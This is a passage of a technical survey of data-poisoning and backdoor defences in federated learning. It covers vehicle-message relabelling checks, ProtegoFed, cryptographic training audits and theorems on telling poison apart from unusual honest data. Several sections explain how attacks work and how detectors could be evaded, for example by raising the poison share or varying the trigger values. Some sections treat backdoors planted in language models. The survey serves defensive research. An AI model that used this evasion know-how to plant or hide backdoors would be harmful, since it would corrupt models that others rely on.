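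Another approach, *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), calculates the update that a few trusted examples of each class would produce, and checks whether a client's update could be a mixture of these. A client with only one class can pass this check as easily as a client with ten. FUSE is designed for a form of federated learning that gives more weight to clients on whose data the model does badly. At an alpha of 1, it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the updates from such clients when they were honest. The tests used manipulated updates that aimed to lower accuracy, not backdoors. The server also needs trusted examples of every class, including the rare disease, and these may be hard to find outside the hospital that treats it.

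## A relabelling check run on each vehicle's own data

A check that runs on the client can remove suspicious examples without excluding the whole hospital or vehicle. Sagduyu and colleagues tested such a check in federated training against poisoned examples that keep their original labels.

### The attack on safety messages

Vehicles broadcast short safety messages about their position, speed and acceleration, and a false one could make another car brake unnecessarily. In the experiment, each vehicle trains a small network to classify messages as benign or malicious from up to 22 features. Each vehicle then averages its model with those of the vehicles it can currently reach, without a central server.

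The attacker picks the features that most influence the classifier. For each one, it takes a value from the top 1% of the compromised vehicle's malicious messages. It writes these values into 10% of the vehicle's benign messages and leaves the label "benign", so the model learns to associate this combination of values with that label. The attack succeeds when the attacker writes the same values into a malicious message and the model classifies it as benign. Sagduyu and colleagues say the attack has no explicit trigger, but the fixed values act as one, so the attack is close to a backdoor.

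The labels may no longer be correct. In this dataset "benign" means physically consistent, and a message with several extreme values might not be. A human checker who saw the altered numbers might well call it malicious. The poison is clean-label in that the attacker doesn't change the labels, but it is probably easier to detect than a poisoned frog photo that still looks like a frog.

### Five suspicion scores

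Before training starts, each vehicle gives every message labelled "benign" five scores.

- **Distance.** How much closer the message lies to the average malicious message than to the average benign one.
- **Extreme values.** The number of features that reach the top range of the malicious messages.
- **Neighbours.** The share of malicious labels among the 11 most similar messages.
- **Loss.** How badly the label "benign" fits the model's prediction.
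- **Near-duplicates.** A score that rises with the number of almost identical messages.

The distance score measures each feature in standard deviations. If $\mu_{B,k}$ and $\sigma_{B,k}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $k$ among benign messages, and $\mu_{M,k}$ and $\sigma_{M,k}$ the same among malicious ones, then

$$s_{\text{dist}}=\sum_k\left(\frac{x_k-\mu_{B,k}}{\sigma_{B,k}}\right)^2-\sum_k\left(\frac{x_k-\mu_{M,k}}{\sigma_{M,k}}\right)^2 .$$

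An invented example uses two features, the errors in a message's reported speed and position. Clean benign messages have a mean speed error of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean position error of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Malicious messages have a mean speed error of 8 with a standard deviation of 4, and a mean position error of 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The attacker gives the poisoned message a speed error of 18 and a position error of 22. It scores (17² + 10²) − (2.5² + 2.4²) = 377, while an ordinary message with an error of 2 in both features scores −3.8.

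But the vehicle's data doesn't show which messages are clean. If the vehicle computes the benign mean and standard deviation from all messages labelled "benign", the poison inflates both, and the gap shrinks.

| Messages behind the benign averages | Poisoned message | Ordinary message |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 377.0 | −3.8 |
| 10% poisoned | 4.9 | −4.7 |
| 20% poisoned | −4.3 | −4.4 |

At 10%, the rate in the experiment, the score still separates the two messages clearly. At 20% it barely does.

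The vehicle then adds up the five scores with fixed weights:

$$S=1.75\,s_{\text{dist}}+1.25\,s_{\text{tail}}+0.5\,s_{\text{loss}}+0.5\,s_{\text{knn}}+0.75\,s_{\text{dup}} .$$

Here $s_{\text{tail}}$ is the extreme-value score and $s_{\text{knn}}$ is the neighbour score. Suppose the vehicle has 1,000 messages labelled "benign", of which 100 are poisoned. The distance score adds 8.5 to a poisoned message's total, and its two extreme values add 2.5. If the model gives "benign" a probability of 5%, the loss adds 1.5. The neighbour score probably adds nothing, because the 11 most similar messages are likely to be other poisoned ones, all labelled "benign". The total is then 12.5, compared with about −8.2 for the ordinary message. If the duplicate score is a plain count, the 99 other copies add another 74.

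Finally, the vehicle flags every message whose total is at least 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. It relabels the flagged messages with the highest totals "malicious", up to a set number. It may delete the remaining flagged messages, depending on a stricter threshold and a second limit.

### How far the result reaches

Sagduyu and colleagues show in a graph that the attack succeeded more often as the attacker compromised more vehicles, but that its success rate stayed low when the check was used. Their graph also shows that accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed in either case. They do not report true or false positive rates or vary label skew as a separate factor.

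The cut-off works only while poison is fairly rare on each vehicle. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a vehicle's benign-labelled messages are poisoned and all have the same high total, that total can be at most $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations above the mean. At 10% poison the limit is 3, which is above the cut-off of 2.25. Above about 16.5%, the limit falls below 2.25 and the check flags none of the poisoned messages. An attacker could therefore evade the check by poisoning more messages.

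On a vehicle with no poison, the check would instead flag clean messages, because some will always lie far above the mean. If the totals followed a normal distribution, it would flag about 12 of 1,000 clean messages. Relabelling them would add false labels to clean data. The messages most likely to be mislabelled are genuine ones that look suspicious, such as those from a car braking in an emergency.

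Label skew causes a more basic difficulty, because a vehicle may have few or no malicious messages. A vehicle that has never received one can't compute the distance or extreme-value scores, and its neighbour score is always zero, so only the loss and duplicate scores remain. The attack as described also copies values from malicious messages on the vehicle, but an attacker could bring those values from elsewhere. A vehicle with only a handful of malicious messages can compute all five scores, but its estimate of the top 1% is little more than the largest value it has seen.

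The check also fits this attack closely. The attack repeatedly writes the same values from the top of the malicious range, and the check has one score that counts repeats and another that counts values from the top of that range. An attacker who knew this could vary the values slightly and choose less extreme ones. That might weaken the attack too, but Sagduyu and colleagues don't test it or report what each score contributes.

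They do analyse an attacker who decides whether an attack is worthwhile, in a game where the defender decides whether to run the check. Suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the check and 10% with it, and running the check burdens the defender as much as a 14-point rise in attack success would. If attacking is worthwhile only when the check is off, neither side settles on a fixed choice. The attacker attacks with a probability of 14/70, or 20%, which is the check's burden divided by the 70-point drop in attack success it brings. A less burdensome check therefore means fewer attacks, but not zero, because a defender who expected no attacks would stop running it.

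The game assumes that the attacker cannot switch off the check on a compromised vehicle, so it covers tampered data but not an attacker who controls the vehicle's software.

### Filters that pool a summary

A client that holds a lot of poison, like the one in the earlier example with 50 poisoned dogs among 100, may be unable to tell which of its examples are normal. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets clients help one another identify them. Its clients are honest organisations that fine-tune a language model on questions and answers collected from users, some of whom have planted poison.

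Each client computes each example's gradient for one small part of the model, converts the gradients into frequencies and clusters the results. It sends the server only the average of its largest cluster. The server clusters these averages, discards the outliers and sends back the average of the main group. Each client then adds this average to its own data as an extra point, clusters again, and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as that point.

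The attackers added a trigger to the input and a malicious link to the answer, so the poison was not clean-label. On evenly spread data with 10% of the data poisoned, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poison. When each of the 25 clients ran GraCeFul, a detector designed for pooled data, alone, it found 68% to 83% of the poison on one of the four datasets and all of it on another.

Zhao and colleagues also tested uneven data, but they varied the share of poison on each client rather than the mix of topics or classes. When poison outnumbered clean examples on some clients, local clustering alone found about half of the poison, and adding the shared average raised this to nearly 100%. On one dataset, however, roughly half of the examples that ProtegoFed removed were clean.

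This is good evidence that a small shared summary can correct a client that is mostly poisoned. It is weaker evidence that the method works under label skew. If a client's clean examples are unlike everyone else's, the shared average might fall in the wrong cluster and cause the client to throw away its rare data. The method also relies on backdoor examples having distinctive gradients, which a few clean-label images aimed at one target may not have.

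Zhao and colleagues tested malicious clients that skipped the filter and sent misleading averages. With 40% of clients malicious, the honest clients still found 99.5% of their own poisoned data. But the malicious clients kept training on theirs, and the backdoor worked 40% of the time until the researchers added FreqFed, which filters clients' updates at the server.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) has each client flag examples with spectral signatures and activation clustering. The client trains a small image generator on the flagged examples rather than deleting them, and the server later uses the combined generators to make the global model forget what it learned from such images. On CIFAR-10 with false-label backdoors and an alpha of 0.5, average attack success fell from 98% to 4%.

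That figure is weak evidence for the filter itself. Activation clustering, as Wehbi and colleagues use it, flags the smaller of the two clusters in every class, even when a client has no poisoned data. They measure the finished model's accuracy and attack success, which don't show how many poisoned images the clients found. The server also retrains the model on 500 clean images from the test set, which could explain some of the improvement and inflate the measured accuracy. Wehbi and colleagues also assume that malicious clients run every step as instructed.

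### Proving that a client followed the rules

Cryptography can test that last assumption. A client first publishes a commitment, which hides its data but prevents the client from changing the data later. It can then give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement about the hidden data is true without revealing the data. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this to models built from decision trees. Under its definition, someone can give a proof of training only if they know a dataset from which the training procedure produced the model. The definition doesn't require that dataset to be free of poison.

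*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses spot checks because proving every step of training is slow. Each client seals its data before training and its gradients as it produces them. A committee then picks some steps at random and repeats them on data split into encrypted shares, so that no member sees the examples. The repeated gradient never matches the client's exactly, because the two computations round numbers differently, so the committee measures the usual difference on 100 honest steps and rejects anything clearly larger.

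When Su and colleagues audited every step, no attack passed and the committee rejected no honest steps. One attack swapped labels after the client had sealed the correct ones, so the gradient didn't match the sealed data. A client that sealed false labels from the start would pass, as would one that sealed clean-label poison. Su and colleagues say that their method does not stop a client that trains faithfully on poisoned data.

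Audits would still prevent much of what a hostile client can do. CACTUS requires a false training objective, which repeating a training step would expose. If each round counts as one step per node, three malicious nodes would take 60 steps over 20 rounds. Auditing 1% of steps would give a 45% chance of catching at least one of these, and auditing 10% would almost certainly catch one. The malicious client in Yang and colleagues' experiment would have to give up its extra training penalty, but it could keep its altered images.

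Random audits take much less time than full proofs. For five clients and 1,000 rounds with a tiny network, Su and colleagues estimate that checking would take about 19 seconds at a 1% audit rate and more than three hours with zero-knowledge proofs. The low rate works only if a client loses a deposit when caught. Su and colleagues set the deposit to deter clients from skipping work, but a backdoor could be worth far more to an attacker than the computation saved by skipping work.

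*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) lets a federation choose which conditions each client must prove. In its basic example, a client proves that its model reaches an agreed loss on its sealed data and that it has not exaggerated the size of its dataset. The proof does not cover the training itself. The condition helped against crude attacks. In a test with digit images spread evenly across clients, 20% of clients sent a model that always predicted "0" during two of the 100 rounds. Final accuracy was 49% with the condition and 33% without it. A model trained on clean-label poison would normally pass, because it fits the client's own data well.

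| What the malicious client does | Proof of low loss | Audit of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a useless model | Usually fails | Fails if audited |
| Uses a false training objective with correct labels | Probably passes | Fails if audited |
| Trains as instructed on clean-label poison | Passes | Passes |

A federation could in principle make the relabelling check one of its conditions. Each vehicle would prove that it had scored its sealed messages, relabelled or removed the suspicious ones, and trained on the result. George and colleagues allow such conditions but don't test one, and the proof could take a lot of computation. Their simplest proof took 80 seconds on a 32-thread server for four small images, although checking it took less than a second. The neighbour score alone compares about 500,000 pairs among 1,000 messages, though a vehicle would have to prove this step only once,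 before training.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem by letting the server prove that it excluded outlying updates by the published rule and averaged the rest correctly. This would stop a dishonest server from quietly dropping a hospital. But the proof hides which clients the server excluded, so a hospital that the rule rejects would not learn of it from the proof.

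A proof that a client ran the vehicle check correctly doesn't establish that the sealed data is genuine. The check compares each benign message with the vehicle's own malicious ones, and a hostile client can invent those. If it made up malicious messages with enormous errors, the threshold for extreme values would rise, and the poison would look ordinary by comparison even though the client ran the check as required.

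George and colleagues suggest that clients register their data when they join, which would prevent later substitutions but wouldn't address poison already in the data. They also mention using digital signatures to establish where data came from. A signature could show that a particular camera took a photo, even if the road sign in the photo was doctored.

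## What has been proved about telling poison from unusual data

Data can be poisoned even when its origin is proven, so a detector has to examine the data itself or, on the server, the updates computed from it. Several groups have studied when such detection is possible. Most of their results concern false labels or clients that can send arbitrary updates, and these need further argument before they apply to clean-label poison.

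### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish backdoor examples from examples with naturally occurring features. In one experiment on pooled data, they created a clean-label backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photos of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a photo of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Naturally occurring features can also act as triggers without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

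The argument rests on examples and is not stated as a formal theorem. Suppose the attacker's dataset is identical to one that an honest photographer who likes cats in hats might have collected. A detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the poison or flags honest photos. A better network would not help, because the defender needs information from outside the dataset.

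An honest explanation for unusual data is more plausible when clients' data differ. If all the clients' photos came from one pool, each client would have about the same share of cat photos with hats, and a client with many more would stand out. When clients differ, that client may simply be someone who photographs cats in hats.

Poison can therefore be indistinguishable from honest data, but existing attacks often don't achieve this. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no earlier poisoning attack is formally guaranteed to be undetectable, and that poison can leave separable traces in a network's features.

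Every detector thus relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how the common ones fail. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poison forms a separate group in feature space, but an attacker who knows the defence can avoid this. Other detectors assume a small trigger, which does not hold if the trigger is a larger object such as a hat. One detector assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, but correctly labelled poison may help. Certified defences, which guarantee that a limited number of poisons cannot succeed, assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples, but real datasets contain rare features that matter.

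### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more example changes the model. Take all the training images with some feature, such as a hat. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average margin on such an image when the image itself is left out of training and $k$ others with the feature are included. The margin is the lead of the labelled class over the other classes. The feature's strength is

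$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

The assumption is that, at a chosen $k$, the trigger is stronger by some fixed gap than any other feature that appears in the same number of images. The argument for this is based on the attack's success. A model that has seen no poison should do badly on triggered images, and a model trained on all the poison should give the attacker's answer, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and the defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first.

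To measure a feature's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affects the margin on every other. The main step of their proof shows that a feature's strength is roughly the average influence its images have on one another, minus the average influence the remaining images have on them. If the trigger is sufficiently stronger than other features and the estimates are accurate enough, the poisoned images score higher than any other set of the same size. Finding that set exactly takes too much computation, so they use an approximate search.

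Four of the eight tests used clean-label backdoors. In one, the model correctly classified 41.9% of triggered test images without a defence, and 84.8% after the detector removed suspect images and the researchers retrained the model. In the other three, accuracy rose from between 52% and 76% to about 84%. But the detector removed 5,000 of the 50,000 training images each time. At the lowest poison rate, 1.5%, at most 750 of those could have been poisoned, so the detector removed at least 4,250 clean images, a false positive rate of at least 8.6%.

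Targeted poisoning is less likely to meet the assumption. In a backdoor, the training images and the attacker's test images share a trigger, so $g$ reflects the attack's success. Targeted poison instead acts on a single photo outside the training set. A frog photo altered by gradient matching still looks like a frog, and a model trained without such poison probably classifies it as one, so $g$ starts high and has little room to rise. Feature-collision poison may be easier to find, because a clean network places it among the airplanes and $g$ starts low. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test either kind of targeted poison.

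Honest rare data may meet the assumption better than subtle poison does. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, since one more photo of it quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. A rare disease that only one hospital treats could be strong in the same way, and the detector might remove those patients' records instead of the poison. The method also works only on pooled data.

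### Eight zeros and two ones

The same problem arises on the server. Suppose each client's update is a single number, and that eight clients report 0 and two report 1. The right average is 0 if the two are malicious and 0.2 if all ten clients are honest. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so it must give the same output. An output of 0.1 is wrong by 0.1 in both cases, and any other output is wrong by more in one of them.

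Knowing the number of attackers is not enough to identify them. Suppose eight clients report 0, two report 1, and the server knows that exactly two of the ten are malicious. The honest clients' average is 0 if the attackers are the two that report 1, and 0.25 if they are two of those that report 0. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any rule for estimating the average errs by at least 0.125 in one of them.

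This limits detection as well as averaging. If a detector could always identify the malicious clients, the server could average the others without error. The attackers escape detection because they report exactly what honest clients with different data would report.

A limit on how much honest clients differ can rule out one of the worlds. The usual measure is gradient dissimilarity, the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient $g_i$ and the honest average $\bar g$. If $H$ is the set of honest clients, the limit is

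$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2\le G^2 .$$

With six honest 0s and two honest 1s, the left side is 0.1875, so $G$ must be at least 0.43. A defender who knew that $G$ was at most 0.3 could safely reject both 1s. The attackers could then report 0.69, which is just small enough to have come from honest clients, and the unavoidable error would be 0.087. An attacker can pull the average further without being detected when honest clients differ more from one another.

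### Error that more training cannot remove

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extend this argument from one average to a whole training run. They first relax the limit, because a single $G$ for every possible model is unrealistic even in simple tasks. In their example, two honest clients fit a one-parameter model by least squares, and their gradients are $\theta$ and 0. The dissimilarity is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does. They therefore let the limit grow with the average gradient:

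$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 .$$

In the example the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so $G=0$ and $B=1$ are enough.

Their theorem covers $n$ clients, of which $f$ may send anything. It assumes that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least $\mu$. An algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible one only if

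$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 .$$

If $B$ is zero, an algorithm may be able to tolerate any malicious share below a half. If $B$ is 1, the limit falls to a third.

The proof again uses two worlds. One group of $f$ clients has losses that are lowest at a distant point $z$, and another group of $f$ clients has losses that are lowest at zero. The remaining clients' losses are also lowest at zero but are much flatter. The first group is malicious in one world and the second group in the other, but the server receives the same losses in both, so any model it chooses is too far from the best one in at least one world. Once the malicious share reaches the limit, one can make the flat losses ever flatter and move $z$ ever further away without violating the dissimilarity condition, so the error has no upper bound.

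The next table gives the factor that multiplies $G^2/8\mu$ for 100 clients.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | $B^2=0$ | $B^2=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.462 | 6 |
| 25 | 0.5 | No guarantee possible |

In an experiment on handwritten digits with one class per client, Allouah and colleagues had the malicious clients reverse their gradients. Training failed under all four robust aggregation rules once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

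In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) divide the error into a part that shrinks with more training and a part that never does. For the second part, they construct two problems with different solutions and an aggregation rule that returns the same result for both. Training then follows the same path on both problems and ends up wrong on at least one, however many rounds it runs.

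The permanent error depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the dissimilarity. Each rule has a coefficient $c$ such that the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $c$ times the honest clients' dissimilarity. With 10% of clients malicious, the formulas that Shi and colleagues list give about 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the median and 6.75 for Krum. The best possible value is 0.125. Krum's coefficient stays at 6 or more even when attackers are very rare, which fits its loss of accuracy on uneven data when nobody attacks. These are worst-case guarantees, and a rule may do much better in practice.

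These theorems concern the honest clients' average loss or its gradient. A single clean-label attacker who targets one photo can leave both almost unchanged, so an aggregation rule could reach the best possible bound and still fail to stop the attack.

### When the plain average is as good as any rule

Robust rules pay for their protection by ignoring some honest clients. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show when that price is too high. They study clients that train as instructed on data with false labels. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned clients and $\bar p$ their average gradient. Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average $\bar g$. The main step is that the plain average of all clients can stray only so far:

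$$\lVert(1-\delta)\bar g+\delta\bar p-\bar g\rVert=\delta\,\lVert\bar p-\bar g\rVert\le\delta A .$$

In the example with ten clients, the plain average is 0.2. Its error is 0.2 if the two ones are malicious and 0.05 if two of the zeros are. A rule that discards both ones has no error in the first case but an error of 0.25 in the second. The plain average therefore has a slightly smaller worst-case error, 0.2 compared with 0.25, even though it doesn't try to find the attackers.

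With the plain average, the part of the squared gradient that never disappears over a whole training run is of order $\delta^2A^2$. Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm that ignores the clients' identities can guarantee better than order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$, where $\xi$ is the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. When the data is so uneven that $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, no such algorithm can improve on the plain average's guarantee by more than a constant factor. They prove that the two are this close for a simple linear classifier if every honest client has a class to itself. For neural networks, they measured $\xi$ and $A$ in that split and found them close.

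They also trained a small network on handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which replaced some or all of its labels with false ones. FABA and LFighter are defences that discard suspicious gradients. The table gives the final model's accuracy.

| Dirichlet alpha | Labels falsified on the poisoned client | Plain average | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
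| 0.1 | 20% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 94.4% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

When a client falsified all its labels, plain averaging beat the defences only if the data were extremely uneven. At an alpha of 0.1, which is already severe skew, it still lost to LFighter by 11 percentage points. When the client falsified only a fifth of its labels, plain averaging did best at 0.1 too. The sparse poison reduced accuracy less than the defences did by discarding honest gradients.

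### From false labels to correct ones

The theorem concerns altered labels, but part of its reasoning also applies to clean-label poison. In the linear classifier, an example's gradient for each class is its feature vector $a$ multiplied by the predicted probability minus the label. That difference always lies between −1 and 1, and Peng and colleagues use this to show that the whole gradient is never longer than $2\lVert a\rVert$, whatever the label. A clean-label attacker changes the features slightly and leaves the label alone, so this limit barely changes and a guarantee of the same form still holds for the plain average.

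The claim that no rule can do much better does not carry over to clean-label poison so easily. Peng and colleagues prove it by constructing two scenarios in which the losses depend only on the labels, and the attacker can make the scenarios look alike by changing labels. An attacker who must keep the labels correct could not do this, so better rules for clean-label poison might exist. Proving that none exist would require scenarios that differ in the images instead.

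The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker controls the training. A client that multiplies its update by ten can increase $A$ about tenfold, and the theorem does not cover the false training objective in CACTUS either. Limiting the size of updates would restore a bound.

Even where the guarantee holds, it does not protect a single target. Yang and colleagues reported that their attack always succeeded under plain averaging, which is consistent with the theorem.

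### Triggers that a defender can reconstruct

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use false labels alone to plant a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can trigger. Such a backdoor relies on a hidden rule, called the verifier, that determines which inputs are triggers. If training on poisoned labels makes the model follow the verifier, the training procedure has learned the verifier from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the verifier is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

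Kaneko tested both cases on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. The easy verifier checked whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The hard verifier combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. The models memorised most of their training examples, but on new inputs neither they nor the defender's reconstructions did better than chance.

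The proof covers only dirty-label backdoors. It requires that the verifier affect the training data only through the labels, and that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A clean-label backdoor breaks the second condition when, for example, the training images with a yellow square are all speed-limit signs but the attacker's test images are stop signs. Kaneko also excludes inputs optimised to carry the secret, and the altered pixels in gradient matching similarly carry information about the target. The proof does not apply to targeted poisoning, which has no trigger rule to reconstruct.

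Reconstruction is also a different task from detection. The defender in the proof already has labelled examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an earlier incident. A server that has noticed nothing wrong would have to find such examples first. Kaneko's defender could sometimes find them by searching the model for likely triggers, but this mostly failed when the trigger required ten separate strings.

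Attackers who can change the model directly can do more. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that whoever trains certain networks can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even to someone who can read every weight. This result does not transfer directly to federated learning, because a malicious client controls only its own update.

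### Information that separates the two worlds

These results do not rule out detection by a defender who knows more than the limits assume, for example about the task. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how the clients' dissimilarity changes during training in regression, instead of assuming one worst-case limit throughout. It gives a convergence bound for any share of malicious clients below one half.

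Trusted data can also help. In the example with ten clients, a trusted sample that shows whether the true average is nearer 0 or 0.25 would settle the question. *SCR* (2026), which detects backdoor examples in pooled data, assumes a small set of clean, labelled reference examples and full access to the training set. As with FLTrust, though, the server may reject honest clients whose data its trusted sample does not represent.

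The server can also use trusted data to repair the model without deciding who is malicious. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine a filter for unusual updates with fine-tuning on a small clean dataset. They argue that the filter catches backdoors that shift an update a long way, while fine-tuning removes those that shift it only a little. With 20 clients, an attacker who knew every honest update broke 13 existing defences using at most four malicious clients, but could not break the three best combinations of filter and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning set had 2,000 examples, fewer than the average client had. Their theory assumes that the clients' data and the trusted data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover label skew. Removing a trigger's effect also does not necessarily correct a single misclassified photo.

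Observing more rounds can average out random noise, but it does not help the defender tell the two worlds above apart, because the malicious clients act in every round like honest clients with different data. The defender needs evidence about where the data came from or what an honest client with that data should send.
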